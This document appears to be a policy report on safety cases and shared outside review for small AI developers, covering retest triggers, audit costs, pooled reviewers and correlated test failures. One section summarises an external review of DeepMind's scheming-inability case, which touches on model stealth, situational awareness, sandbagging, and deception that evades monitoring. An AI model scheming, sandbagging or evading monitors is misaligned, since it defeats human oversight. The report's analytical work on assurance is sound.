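Barrett and colleagues also propose tests that are hard to pass by bluffing. The decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI assistance, or find the flaw in a convincing but faulty AI-written argument. A colleague could set up the second test in a few minutes by changing one step in a copy of the safety case, for instance by counting requests the model refused as tests of the filter. The statement should also record any feeling of unease, because it may point to an awkward fact that the document obscures. If the unease remains after investigation, the team should treat it as a defeater.

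The researchers devised such tests for the robot company in their role-play but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker. Nobody knows how well the tests distinguish real understanding from confident talk, and there is no agreed pass mark. In a very small team, the examiner may also be a friend who wants to release the product. Even so, the questions take only an hour, and a decision-maker who can't answer them discovers a gap in their understanding before any patient is at risk.

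AI can still help by suggesting hazards and defeaters, since a person can judge each suggestion separately and a bad one does little damage. The team should write the argument, because writing it requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

### Keeping the case true

A safety case describes one version of a product in one setting, and parts of it go out of date faster than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models and attacks change quickly. Assurance about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, lasts longer, and assurance about who has the authority to decide lasts longest. They were writing about large companies and did not measure the rates, but the order probably holds for small ones too. Claims based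 on permissions should therefore need updating less often than claims about how a model behaves.

The team should decide in advance which events will trigger a retest.

| Trigger | What to repeat | How the team finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes or retires the model | All tests of the model's behaviour | Supplier's notice; regular test prompts |
| The team changes the instructions, filter or fine-tuning | Tests of the changed part, then the regression tests | Automatic comparison |
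| The product gains a tool or permission | Permission tests and a review of the hazard log | Automatic comparison |
| The product reaches a new site, language or type of user | Review of the hazard log, with tests in the new setting | Customer list; samples of messages |
| A harmful message gets through, or the filter blocks many more than usual | Tests for that hazard, and the argument that relies on them | Logs and complaints |
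| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Prompt injection and refusal tests | A person who follows security news |
| The case reaches its end date | Everything, including the list of hazards | Calendar |

Software can do much of this. An engineer should be able to set up the following system in one or two days, using the free automation tools that come with most code-sharing sites.

1. The engineers keep the safety case in the same repository as the product's code, so that every change to either has a date and an author.
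2. A short file lists exactly what the case covers: the model version, instructions, filter, permissions, clinics and end date.
3. A program compares the live product with this file every night and before each release.
4. If it finds a difference, or the end date has passed, the program blocks the release and switches the product to a safer mode, in which a receptionist approves every message. It then reruns the relevant tests.
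5. The person responsible for the release reads the results, corrects the argument if necessary and approves a new version of the file.

The safer mode matters because a busy team will ignore a warning that has no consequences. It also lets the engineers keep serving customers while they investigate, so they have less reason to override the program.

#### Catching silent changes

The nightly comparison can't detect a change that a supplier makes without changing the model's version number. To detect those changes, the team needs to send the model a fixed set of prompts regularly. Suppose the dental assistant's model normally refuses 90% of requests for a drug dose, and a program sends it 200 such requests every week. The model should refuse about 180 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2.

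If the program raises an alarm at 166 refusals or fewer, chance alone should trigger it less than once in ten years. If the refusal rate dropped to 80%, the alarm would go off in the first week nearly nine times out of ten. A drop to 88% would usually go undetected for months. The weekly test can detect a large change in the model, but it can't replace the filter tests on which the safety claim depends. At typical prices, 200 short prompts and replies cost about a dollar.

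A more sensitive alarm would go off by chance more often. If that happened in one week out of 20, the team would get two or three false alarms a year from this test alone, and more from every test it added. Engineers who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking the alarms seriously.

#### What a person still has to do

Lee and colleagues envisage software that goes further and updates the safety case itself after every design change or round of tests. This would keep the figures current, but it could also produce the kind of document that worries Barrett and colleagues, one that is accurate but unfamiliar to everyone responsible for it. A tiny developer can let software update the test results and suspend an expired case, but have a person make any changes to the claims or the argument.

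Software also can't detect that the list of hazards is incomplete, or that a receptionist has stopped reading the drafts before approving them. The café owner's four-weekly review is a good model for catching such problems. Every four weeks, one engineer can spend an hour reading complaints, blocked messages and a random sample of ordinary ones, and asking one or two clinics how their staff actually use the assistant. The engineer records anything surprising in the hazard log with a date and a name.

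## Can small developers share outside reviewers?

If twenty small developers hired one reviewer together, each might pay about a tenth of what it would pay alone. No such pool appears to exist yet for tiny AI developers, although a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 comes close. Evidence from other industries suggests that a shared reviewer is more likely to be honest if someone other than the firms under review chooses the reviewer, pays a realistic fee and rechecks some of the work.

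### The price of a review for one company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside reviews of the largest AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the reviewers have more access, spend longer on the review and take less on trust. The costs in the table are the paper's estimates, made "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
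|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off, and a little private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
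| 2 (moderate) | Several months; some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
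| 4 (very high) | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in how much the reviewers trust the company. Level 1 reviewers take its statements largely at face value, while level 2 reviewers rerun a sample of its tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

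A tiny developer can't pay for either. At the assumed rate of $600 a day for an engineer, $300,000 would pay for 500 working days, or about two engineers for a year. The staff cost of a month's safety testing is one twenty-fifth of that $300,000. Brundage and colleagues accept that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they had to undergo even the cheapest audit.

The levels are also an awkward fit for a tiny developer, because they are meant for companies with many models and a lot of private research. A level 1 audit normally reveals little about the company as a whole, but Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the one system. The makers of the dental assistant are such a company. They can't give a reviewer several versions of their rented model or switch off its supplier's filters, but they can offer the product's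 code, instructions, permissions and logs, which matter more for their safety claims.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, suggests that a cheaper kind of review, "targeted confirmation", may suffice for models far from any dangerous threshold. The reviewer works from the developer's own assessment instead of designing a new one. They can repeat the most important tests, consider whether those tests measure what they are supposed to, and check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. One person could probably do all three for a ten-page safety case in about two weeks.

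### What sharing saves

Suppose 20 developers of customer-service assistants each put $20,000 toward things they all need. The combined $400,000 could pay for a set of tests, the reviewer's software, a standard contract, and a close study of the two or three rented models that most of them use.

Each firm also pays $25,000 for work on its own product. At $2,000 a day, $24,000 of this buys 12 days of a reviewer's time, and the rest covers model fees. The reviewer might spend three days reading the safety case, three rerunning tests, four attacking the product and two writing the report. Each firm pays $45,000 in total. A firm that bought the same work alone would pay $425,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for level 1.

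Twelve days is short, but two outside organisations had under a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more powerful system (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

If n firms share a reviewer and split the common cost C equally, each pays C/n plus its own individual cost I. The saving from each additional firm shrinks quickly.

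| Firms in the pool | Share of common cost | Individual work | Total per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | $25,000 | $425,000 |
| 5 | $80,000 | $25,000 | $105,000 |
| 10 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $25,000 | $29,000 |

Growing the pool from 20 members to 100 would save each firm only another $16,000. After that, any large savings would have to come from cutting the individual work, which is the only part where anyone examines the firm's own product.

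The calculation also assumes that the products are alike. If half of the "common" work differed for every product, each firm would pay $10,000 for the half it could share, $200,000 for the half it couldn't, and $25,000 for the individual review, or $235,000 in total. A pool should therefore recruit firms with similar products and hazards, even if this keeps it small.

For a firm with $1 million in annual revenue, $45,000 is 4.5% of the total. That may be reasonable for an agent that handles payments, but it is hard to justify for an assistant that only drafts messages for a receptionist.

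### Six ways to share

Small firms could organise a shared review in at least six ways. The arrangements differ most in who chooses the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Developers, or larger companies through a levy | The fund | Whatever the fund requires every member to show |
| Consortium with one retained auditor | Members, through a fee | The members jointly | Each member's safety case, product and logs |
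| Group certification | Members, through the group | The group hires a certifier, who picks the members to inspect | The group's own inspection records, and a sample of members in full |
| Insurer's standard audit | The developer, through audit fees and premiums | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | Code, settings, logs and the results of the insurer's tests |
| Public evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | Often only a model's answers to test questions |
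| Exchange reviews | Each firm, in staff time | A coordinator, or a random draw | Whatever the other firm agrees to show |

A common fund gives the firms the least control over their reviewer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes one for the largest AI companies. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. At the same rate, twenty tiny developers with $1 million each of such spending would contribute only $10,000 in total, so they would need a much higher rate or a subsidy. The makers of the underlying models could reasonably provide the subsidy, since they profit from products built on those models.

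A consortium is easier to set up because the members only need to agree on a contract. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices. The boiler owners had a strong reason to want strict inspections, since a bad boiler could kill its owner and the association had to pay for the damage. A developer whose product harms strangers has less reason to want strict reviews. The auditor also earns all its income from the consortium, so it could lose that income by upsetting the members. A multi-year contract that the members can't end early over an unwelcome report would reduce this pressure.

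Group certification is common in farming. EU rules let small organic farms form a group that inspects its own members, and an outside certifier then reinspects at least 5% of them each year. This suits farms that grow the same crop in the same way, but works less well for software because one developer's fault may not appear in the others' products. If a certifier examines five of 20 developers at random and one of the 20 has a serious fault, the certifier has a 75% chance of missing it. If four have serious faults, the chance of missing all four is still 28%. The sample is more useful as a check on the group's own inspectors. If, at all five firms, the certifier finds the same problems the inspectors did, readers have some reason to trust the other 15 reports.

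A public evaluator costs the developer little, but may not examine what makes a small product risky. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme of standardised, independent tests using data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Such tests could help a team that trains its own model, but they don't show whether the dental assistant can send one patient's records to another patient. Regulators running a European regulatory sandbox could examine the whole product.

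In an exchange review, two or more small firms try to break each other's products and safety cases. If one engineer spends five days on the other firm's product, the review costs about $3,000 in staff time. But two firms that review each other may both go easy, and neither is likely to have a pharmacist or a security specialist to spare. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry technical knowledge from one to another. That risk is greater when the reviewer is a competitor. Firms can reduce the risks of leniency and leaked knowledge by choosing partners in different markets and arranging the reviews in a circle, so that A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Customers should still treat the result as useful practice for the firms, not as independent assurance.

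### What exists in 2026

Most of the organisations building an AI auditing profession focus on the largest developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported the January launch of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, who led the paper on assurance levels. A small firm cannot simply hire AVERI, which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

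The AI Evaluator Forum, which began in December 2025, brings together eight organisations, including AVERI, METR and Meridian Labs. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and must disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence on the developer. Their pay must not depend on the findings. A pool of tiny developers could copy these conditions into its contract with a shared reviewer at no cost.

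Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are private bodies that a government would license to check AI developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the American advocacy group ARI, states that "no healthy IVO market exists today". ARI wants government examiners to do the work until one develops. In the final phase of the plan, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. The plan applies only to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so it would not cover tiny developers. But a pool of small developers could use the same idea, with each firm choosing one reviewer and the pool assigning another to a random sample of members.

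Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to work on frontier AI safety. If 1,000 tiny developers each needed 12 days of review a year, they would occupy about 55 full-time reviewers. Many of those reviewers could come from outside these organisations, since an ordinary security tester can check permissions and a pharmacist can judge drug advice.

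#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the closest thing to a shared review that an AI agent developer can buy today. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements on subjects such as security, reliability and privacy. An accredited auditor examines the developer's evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. Developers in effect share the cost of writing the standard and building the tests, but each pays for its own audit.

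Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first accredited auditor. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, lists four others besides Schellman, including BDO and Grant Thornton. BSI also offers part of the audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Sensiba, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, describes the certificate as most immediately relevant to organisations that already use agents at scale or are starting to, so a firm of five may find it too much work unless a customer asks for it.

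The certificate can also lead to insurance. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*, an analysis of the insurance market.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises three doubts. AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the developer decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The developer also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

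AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This gives them an incentive to be strict that ordinary audit firms usually lack, but only about losses that the policy pays for. An insurer has little financial reason to look for harms that the policy excludes or that victims are unlikely to trace to the product. The founders' argument is therefore more convincing for a payment error, which a customer will notice and claim for, than for a chatbot that slowly harms a lonely user.

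Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The same advice would apply to a report from any shared reviewer. Some people who design AI audits also sell them. One of AIUC's founders, for example, co-wrote the paper on assurance levels. A pool should ask its reviewers to declare such ties, though the ties don't make their proposals wrong.

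### Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's regulator in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules.

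- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit was likely to cost.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
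- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. The gap was widest for particulates, the soot and dust from factory chimneys. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news report on the trial, 59% of the plants broke the law on particulates, but standard audits cited only 7%.

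Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules, not from better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describes a separate attempt to double government inspections from two to four per plant each year. Preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

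The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. Randomly assigning auditors achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the work, and raising the fee achieves little if nobody checks the audits. Gujarat's regulator evidently found the results persuasive. It began to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

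A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney and comparing the numbers, but two honest AI reviewers can disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. A pool can still rerun a reviewer's tests and permission checks, and a lazy reviewer would save the most time by skipping those. The audited factories also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. A voluntary pool has no such power, and a developer that dislikes its assigned reviewer can leave. Random assignment would therefore work best if customers, an insurer or a regulator accepted only reports from randomly assigned reviewers.

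The 20 developers could afford to pay a second reviewer to repeat the individual work for four randomly chosen members each year. This would cost $100,000 a year in total and raise each firm's annual bill from $45,000 to $50,000.

A pool also spreads the reviewer's income across clients. If 20 clients pay equal fees, losing one costs the reviewer 5% of its revenue, so an unhappy developer has little leverage. This protection disappears if a trade association negotiates for all 20 and can dismiss the reviewer.

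### What banks are allowed to share

European banks already pool some of their audits. Hundreds of banks may use the same cloud company, and each must check that the service is safe. Detailed rules attached to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, let banks audit a shared supplier together or appoint one auditor for all of them. The supplier then avoids hundreds of nearly identical inspections.

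Banks may also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for important services they can't rely on these alone over time. They must make sure that the audit covered the systems they use and that its findings are still current. They must also keep the contractual right to audit the supplier themselves, and they remain responsible if something goes wrong.

Many customers can also share an audit of one supplier, which is the reverse of the pool described above. This may suit tiny developers even better. The 12 dental clinics could jointly appoint a reviewer for the assistant, and if the work cost $45,000, each would pay $3,750. The clinics want to know about real faults, so they have a better reason than the developer to choose a strict reviewer. Each clinic would still have to check its own setting, for instance whether its staff read the list of blocked messages.

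Developers that rent the same model could also ask its supplier for a joint audit. They would probably struggle to get one because, unlike a bank, they can't point to a legal duty that their suppliers must help them meet, and a four-person company's small monthly bill gives it little bargaining power.

### When certificates are too cheap

Sharing a reviewer is supposed to save money by avoiding repeated work. But a review can also be cheap because the reviewer skipped necessary work, and the report may look much the same. Duflo and colleagues saw a warning sign of this in Gujarat, where plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements.

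Delve, an American start-up, is at the centre of a dispute over whether something similar happened with software companies. It sells a system that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2, in which an independent auditor reports on how a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms approved without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the claims include audit conclusions that existed before the period under review had ended, and safeguards marked as effective although evidence was missing. If the claims are accurate, hundreds of companies may hold reports that don't reflect real testing.

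Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports, and its software only gathers information and helps customers meet the requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

A later article, *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. It adds that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. These remain allegations, and similar wording proves little by itself, because honest auditors also use templates. Identical findings would be much harder to explain, because hundreds of companies are unlikely to have the same strengths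 and weaknesses.

A pool of AI developers would face the same temptation, because its members would use common tests and a common report format and would all want to pass quickly. The pool can share the format safely as long as each report includes results that could only have come from the product under review, such as the attacks that failed, the commands the reviewer ran and the faults the developer had to fix. Customers should also be suspicious of a reviewer who never fails anyone.

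The pool can also test the reviewer directly. Once a year, its manager could pick a member at random and have that firm disable one safeguard in the copy of its product that it submits for review. Customers would never use that copy. A reviewer who reports that the safeguard works can't have tested it, and the pool should then have someone else redo that reviewer's other reviews.

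## How much assurance is lost when shared tests and reviewers replace a bespoke review?

Nobody has measured the loss directly. In a simple calculation with invented figures, passing a shared test suite lowers the chance that a product has a serious flaw from 20% to 9%, while passing a bespoke review lowers it to just under 4%. Shared tests are weakest at spotting hazards specific to one product and at finding faults in the safety argument. A few hours of review by a well-chosen outsider can probably make up much of the loss in both areas.

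### What a bespoke review finds

The most detailed public example is the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, published in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

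Google DeepMind argued that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it can match the most skilled humans at stealth and has at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Google DeepMind then reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't sway one another. They then checked the logic of each step, mapped ways the model could cause harm and weighed the evidence. They also built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion did not follow.

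- **The claim was wider than the evidence.** The diagram of the argument stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the evidence concerned only scheming. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees.
- **The harm had no definition.** The case set no threshold for "severe", so the reviewers had to choose their own, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths.
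- **There was no model of the system.** The reviewers drew one up with eleven components, including memory, tools, permissions, monitors and the people who approve the work. The tests examined only the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks, for instance when its instructions describe the computer network it is working in.
- **The central premise had counter-examples.** The case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so.
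- **The tests repeated one another.** Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

The counter-examples were two accidents in ordinary business. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got past the usual checks without stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better counter-example.

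The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the two abilities in real use.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a real release decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, but nobody can say how many faults they missed.

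### Would shared tests have raised the same doubts?

The answers in the table are judgements, since nobody ran a standard suite against the same case. The last column is for a hypothetical shared reviewer who spends a few days on each safety case with a fixed list of questions.

| Finding | Standard test suite | Shared reviewer with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claim wider than the evidence | No | Yes, by comparing the two |
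| "Severe harm" undefined | No | Yes |
| No model of the system | No | Yes, though building the missing model takes longer |
| Counter-examples to the central premise | No | Perhaps, if the reviewer knows the history of software failures |
| Nine of eleven tests alike | Partly, because similar tests tend to give similar results across many models | Yes, by reading the tests |
| No evidence that human oversight works | No | Yes, by asking for records |
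| Model may have underperformed on purpose | Partly, if the suite includes ways to detect this | Yes, by asking what the testers did to rule it out |

Most of these findings are about what the test scores were supposed to prove, and a test suite only produces the scores. A shared reviewer could have raised most of the findings. The timing of the real review suggests that this need not take months, because many of the team's later doubts were already in its members' first notes, at least when combined. Members with more experience of AI and safety work found more. The reviewers add that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before doing more work.

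### Where the assurance goes

Standard test suites mostly cover harms that somebody has already listed. Of the 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 170 covered only known risks and two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 34% stated which risks they left out. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that searching harder does not help, because testers working within a fixed list cannot find harms outside it. A perfect score therefore does not reduce the likelihood of a hazard specific to the product, such as the dental assistant mixing up patients' records.

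A score also doesn't show whether **the argument is sound**. For example, the dental filter's perfect results mean little once reminders bypass it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by examining one part in isolation.

Shared tests also lose some **depth of elicitation**. A standard suite gives every model the same prompts and settings, which makes the scores comparable but suits some models badly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the share of usable answers on one prompt injection test ranged from 38.7% to 100% across 22 models. A bespoke reviewer would investigate a low share and change the set-up. Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford University. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten tests but only 0.25 on four others that required an exactly worded answer,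 probably because the two groups had formatted the prompts differently.

A model's safety depends partly on its **real setting**, meaning the product around it and the people who use it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that tests run through a programming interface can miss features of the finished product, such as the sources it cites and whether its safety mechanisms hold. The users affect how often a weakness shows up. On one test, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1 request in 2,000 concerned self-harm. Multiplying the two rates, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests, gives one failure in about 90,000 requests. If 1 request in 50 to a companion app concerned self-harm, the same model, with the same test score, would fail about once in 2,300 requests.

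Developers can also **tune a product to a known test**, sometimes without meaning to. In R-Judge, a model sorts records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe. The headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be worthless, as anyone who used it would soon see, but it would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*

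Developers who rely on the same check share its blind spots. If a test suite contains no Polish, every product that passes it might fail in Polish, and no developer would learn of the danger from another's results.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one product in five has a serious flaw, a shared test suite catches 60% of flawed products, and sound products always pass. Out of 1,000 products, 200 are flawed. Of these, 80 pass, along with all 800 sound products. A product that passes therefore has an 80/880, or 9.1%, chance of being flawed.

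The table repeats the calculation for other checks. All the catch rates are invented.

| What the product has passed | Chance that it still has a serious flaw | Flaws missed among 50 products, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10 |
| One shared suite that catches 60% | 9.1% | 4 |
| Two such suites with the same blind spots | 9.1% | 4 |
| Two such suites that are independent | 3.8% | 1.6 |
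| A bespoke review that catches 85% | 3.6% | 1.5 |

With these figures, one shared suite provides about two-thirds of the risk reduction that a bespoke review would. A second suite closes nearly all of the remaining gap if it is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to miss the flaws the first suite missed than any other flaws. If both suites miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing.

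The 60% is an average over different kinds of flaw. A suite might catch nearly every agent that obeys hidden instructions but miss every assistant that mixes up patients' records. If the suite doesn't test for the most likely flaw in a developer's system, the developer should still put the chance of a flaw close to 20% after a clean pass.

#### When 50 developers use the same suite

If ten of 50 products have a serious flaw and a test suite misses 40% of these flaws, four flawed products get through on average. This average is the same whether each developer has a separate suite or all of them share one, but sharing can make the misses occur together.

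Suppose ten developers each have a flawed product, and a test suite has a 60% chance of catching each flaw. If the developers use separate suites that miss flaws independently, the chance that all ten products pass is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If the products all have the same flaw, perhaps because they use the same rented model, and every developer uses the same suite, the suite catches the flaw in all ten or in none. There is then a 60% chance that no product passes and a 40% chance that all ten do.

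Ten simultaneous failures are usually worse than ten spread over several years. An insurer may not be able to pay every claim at once, and a clinic that wants to switch suppliers may find that the rival product has the same fault. But a common flaw is easier to repair, because once one developer discovers it, the other nine can fix it within days if the pool has a way to tell them. Improving the shared tests also helps every developer at once. Raising their catch rate from 60% to 70% would prevent one missed flaw, on average, across the 50 products.

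### How often do checkers miss the same thing?

Two checkers rarely fail independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often both miss the same error:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, both would miss 0.5% of errors if their misses were independent. In the worst case, both would miss 5%, ten times as many.

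#### Models and graders

Measurements suggest that AI models' errors are substantially correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

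Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to choose which job applicants to interview. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. The firms made mistakes about the same people, much as developers who share a test suite can all miss the same flaw.

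Adding more AI graders provides surprisingly little extra assurance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the nine votes by 1 + 8 × 0.391, the same correction that applies to tests that resemble one another, gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more similar models could never raise the panel above the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes.

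These were not safety questions, and people disagreed about many of them, so all nine judges may fail together less often in clear-cut cases. But a separate set of questions, about which of two answers was better, gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes. Kohli's figures for human judges were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

With a correlation of 0.39, the two shared suites would together miss 0.16 + 0.39 × 0.24, or about 25%, of the flawed products. A product that passed both would still have a 6.0% chance of a flaw, compared with 3.8% if the suites were independent and 9.1% if they were identical. This is only a guess, since Kohli measured graders and not whole test suites.

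Work on medical and psychological safety suggests the same. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who assessed the same kind of answer. GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it was the judge, but close to last under judges from other companies. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a leading model that rated a dangerous reply as exemplary, although the user had the means of self-harm at hand. Averaging several judges' scores reduced the effect of that mistake but didn't remove it. The paper promotes its own specialised judge, so there is a conflict of interest in its criticism of general ones.

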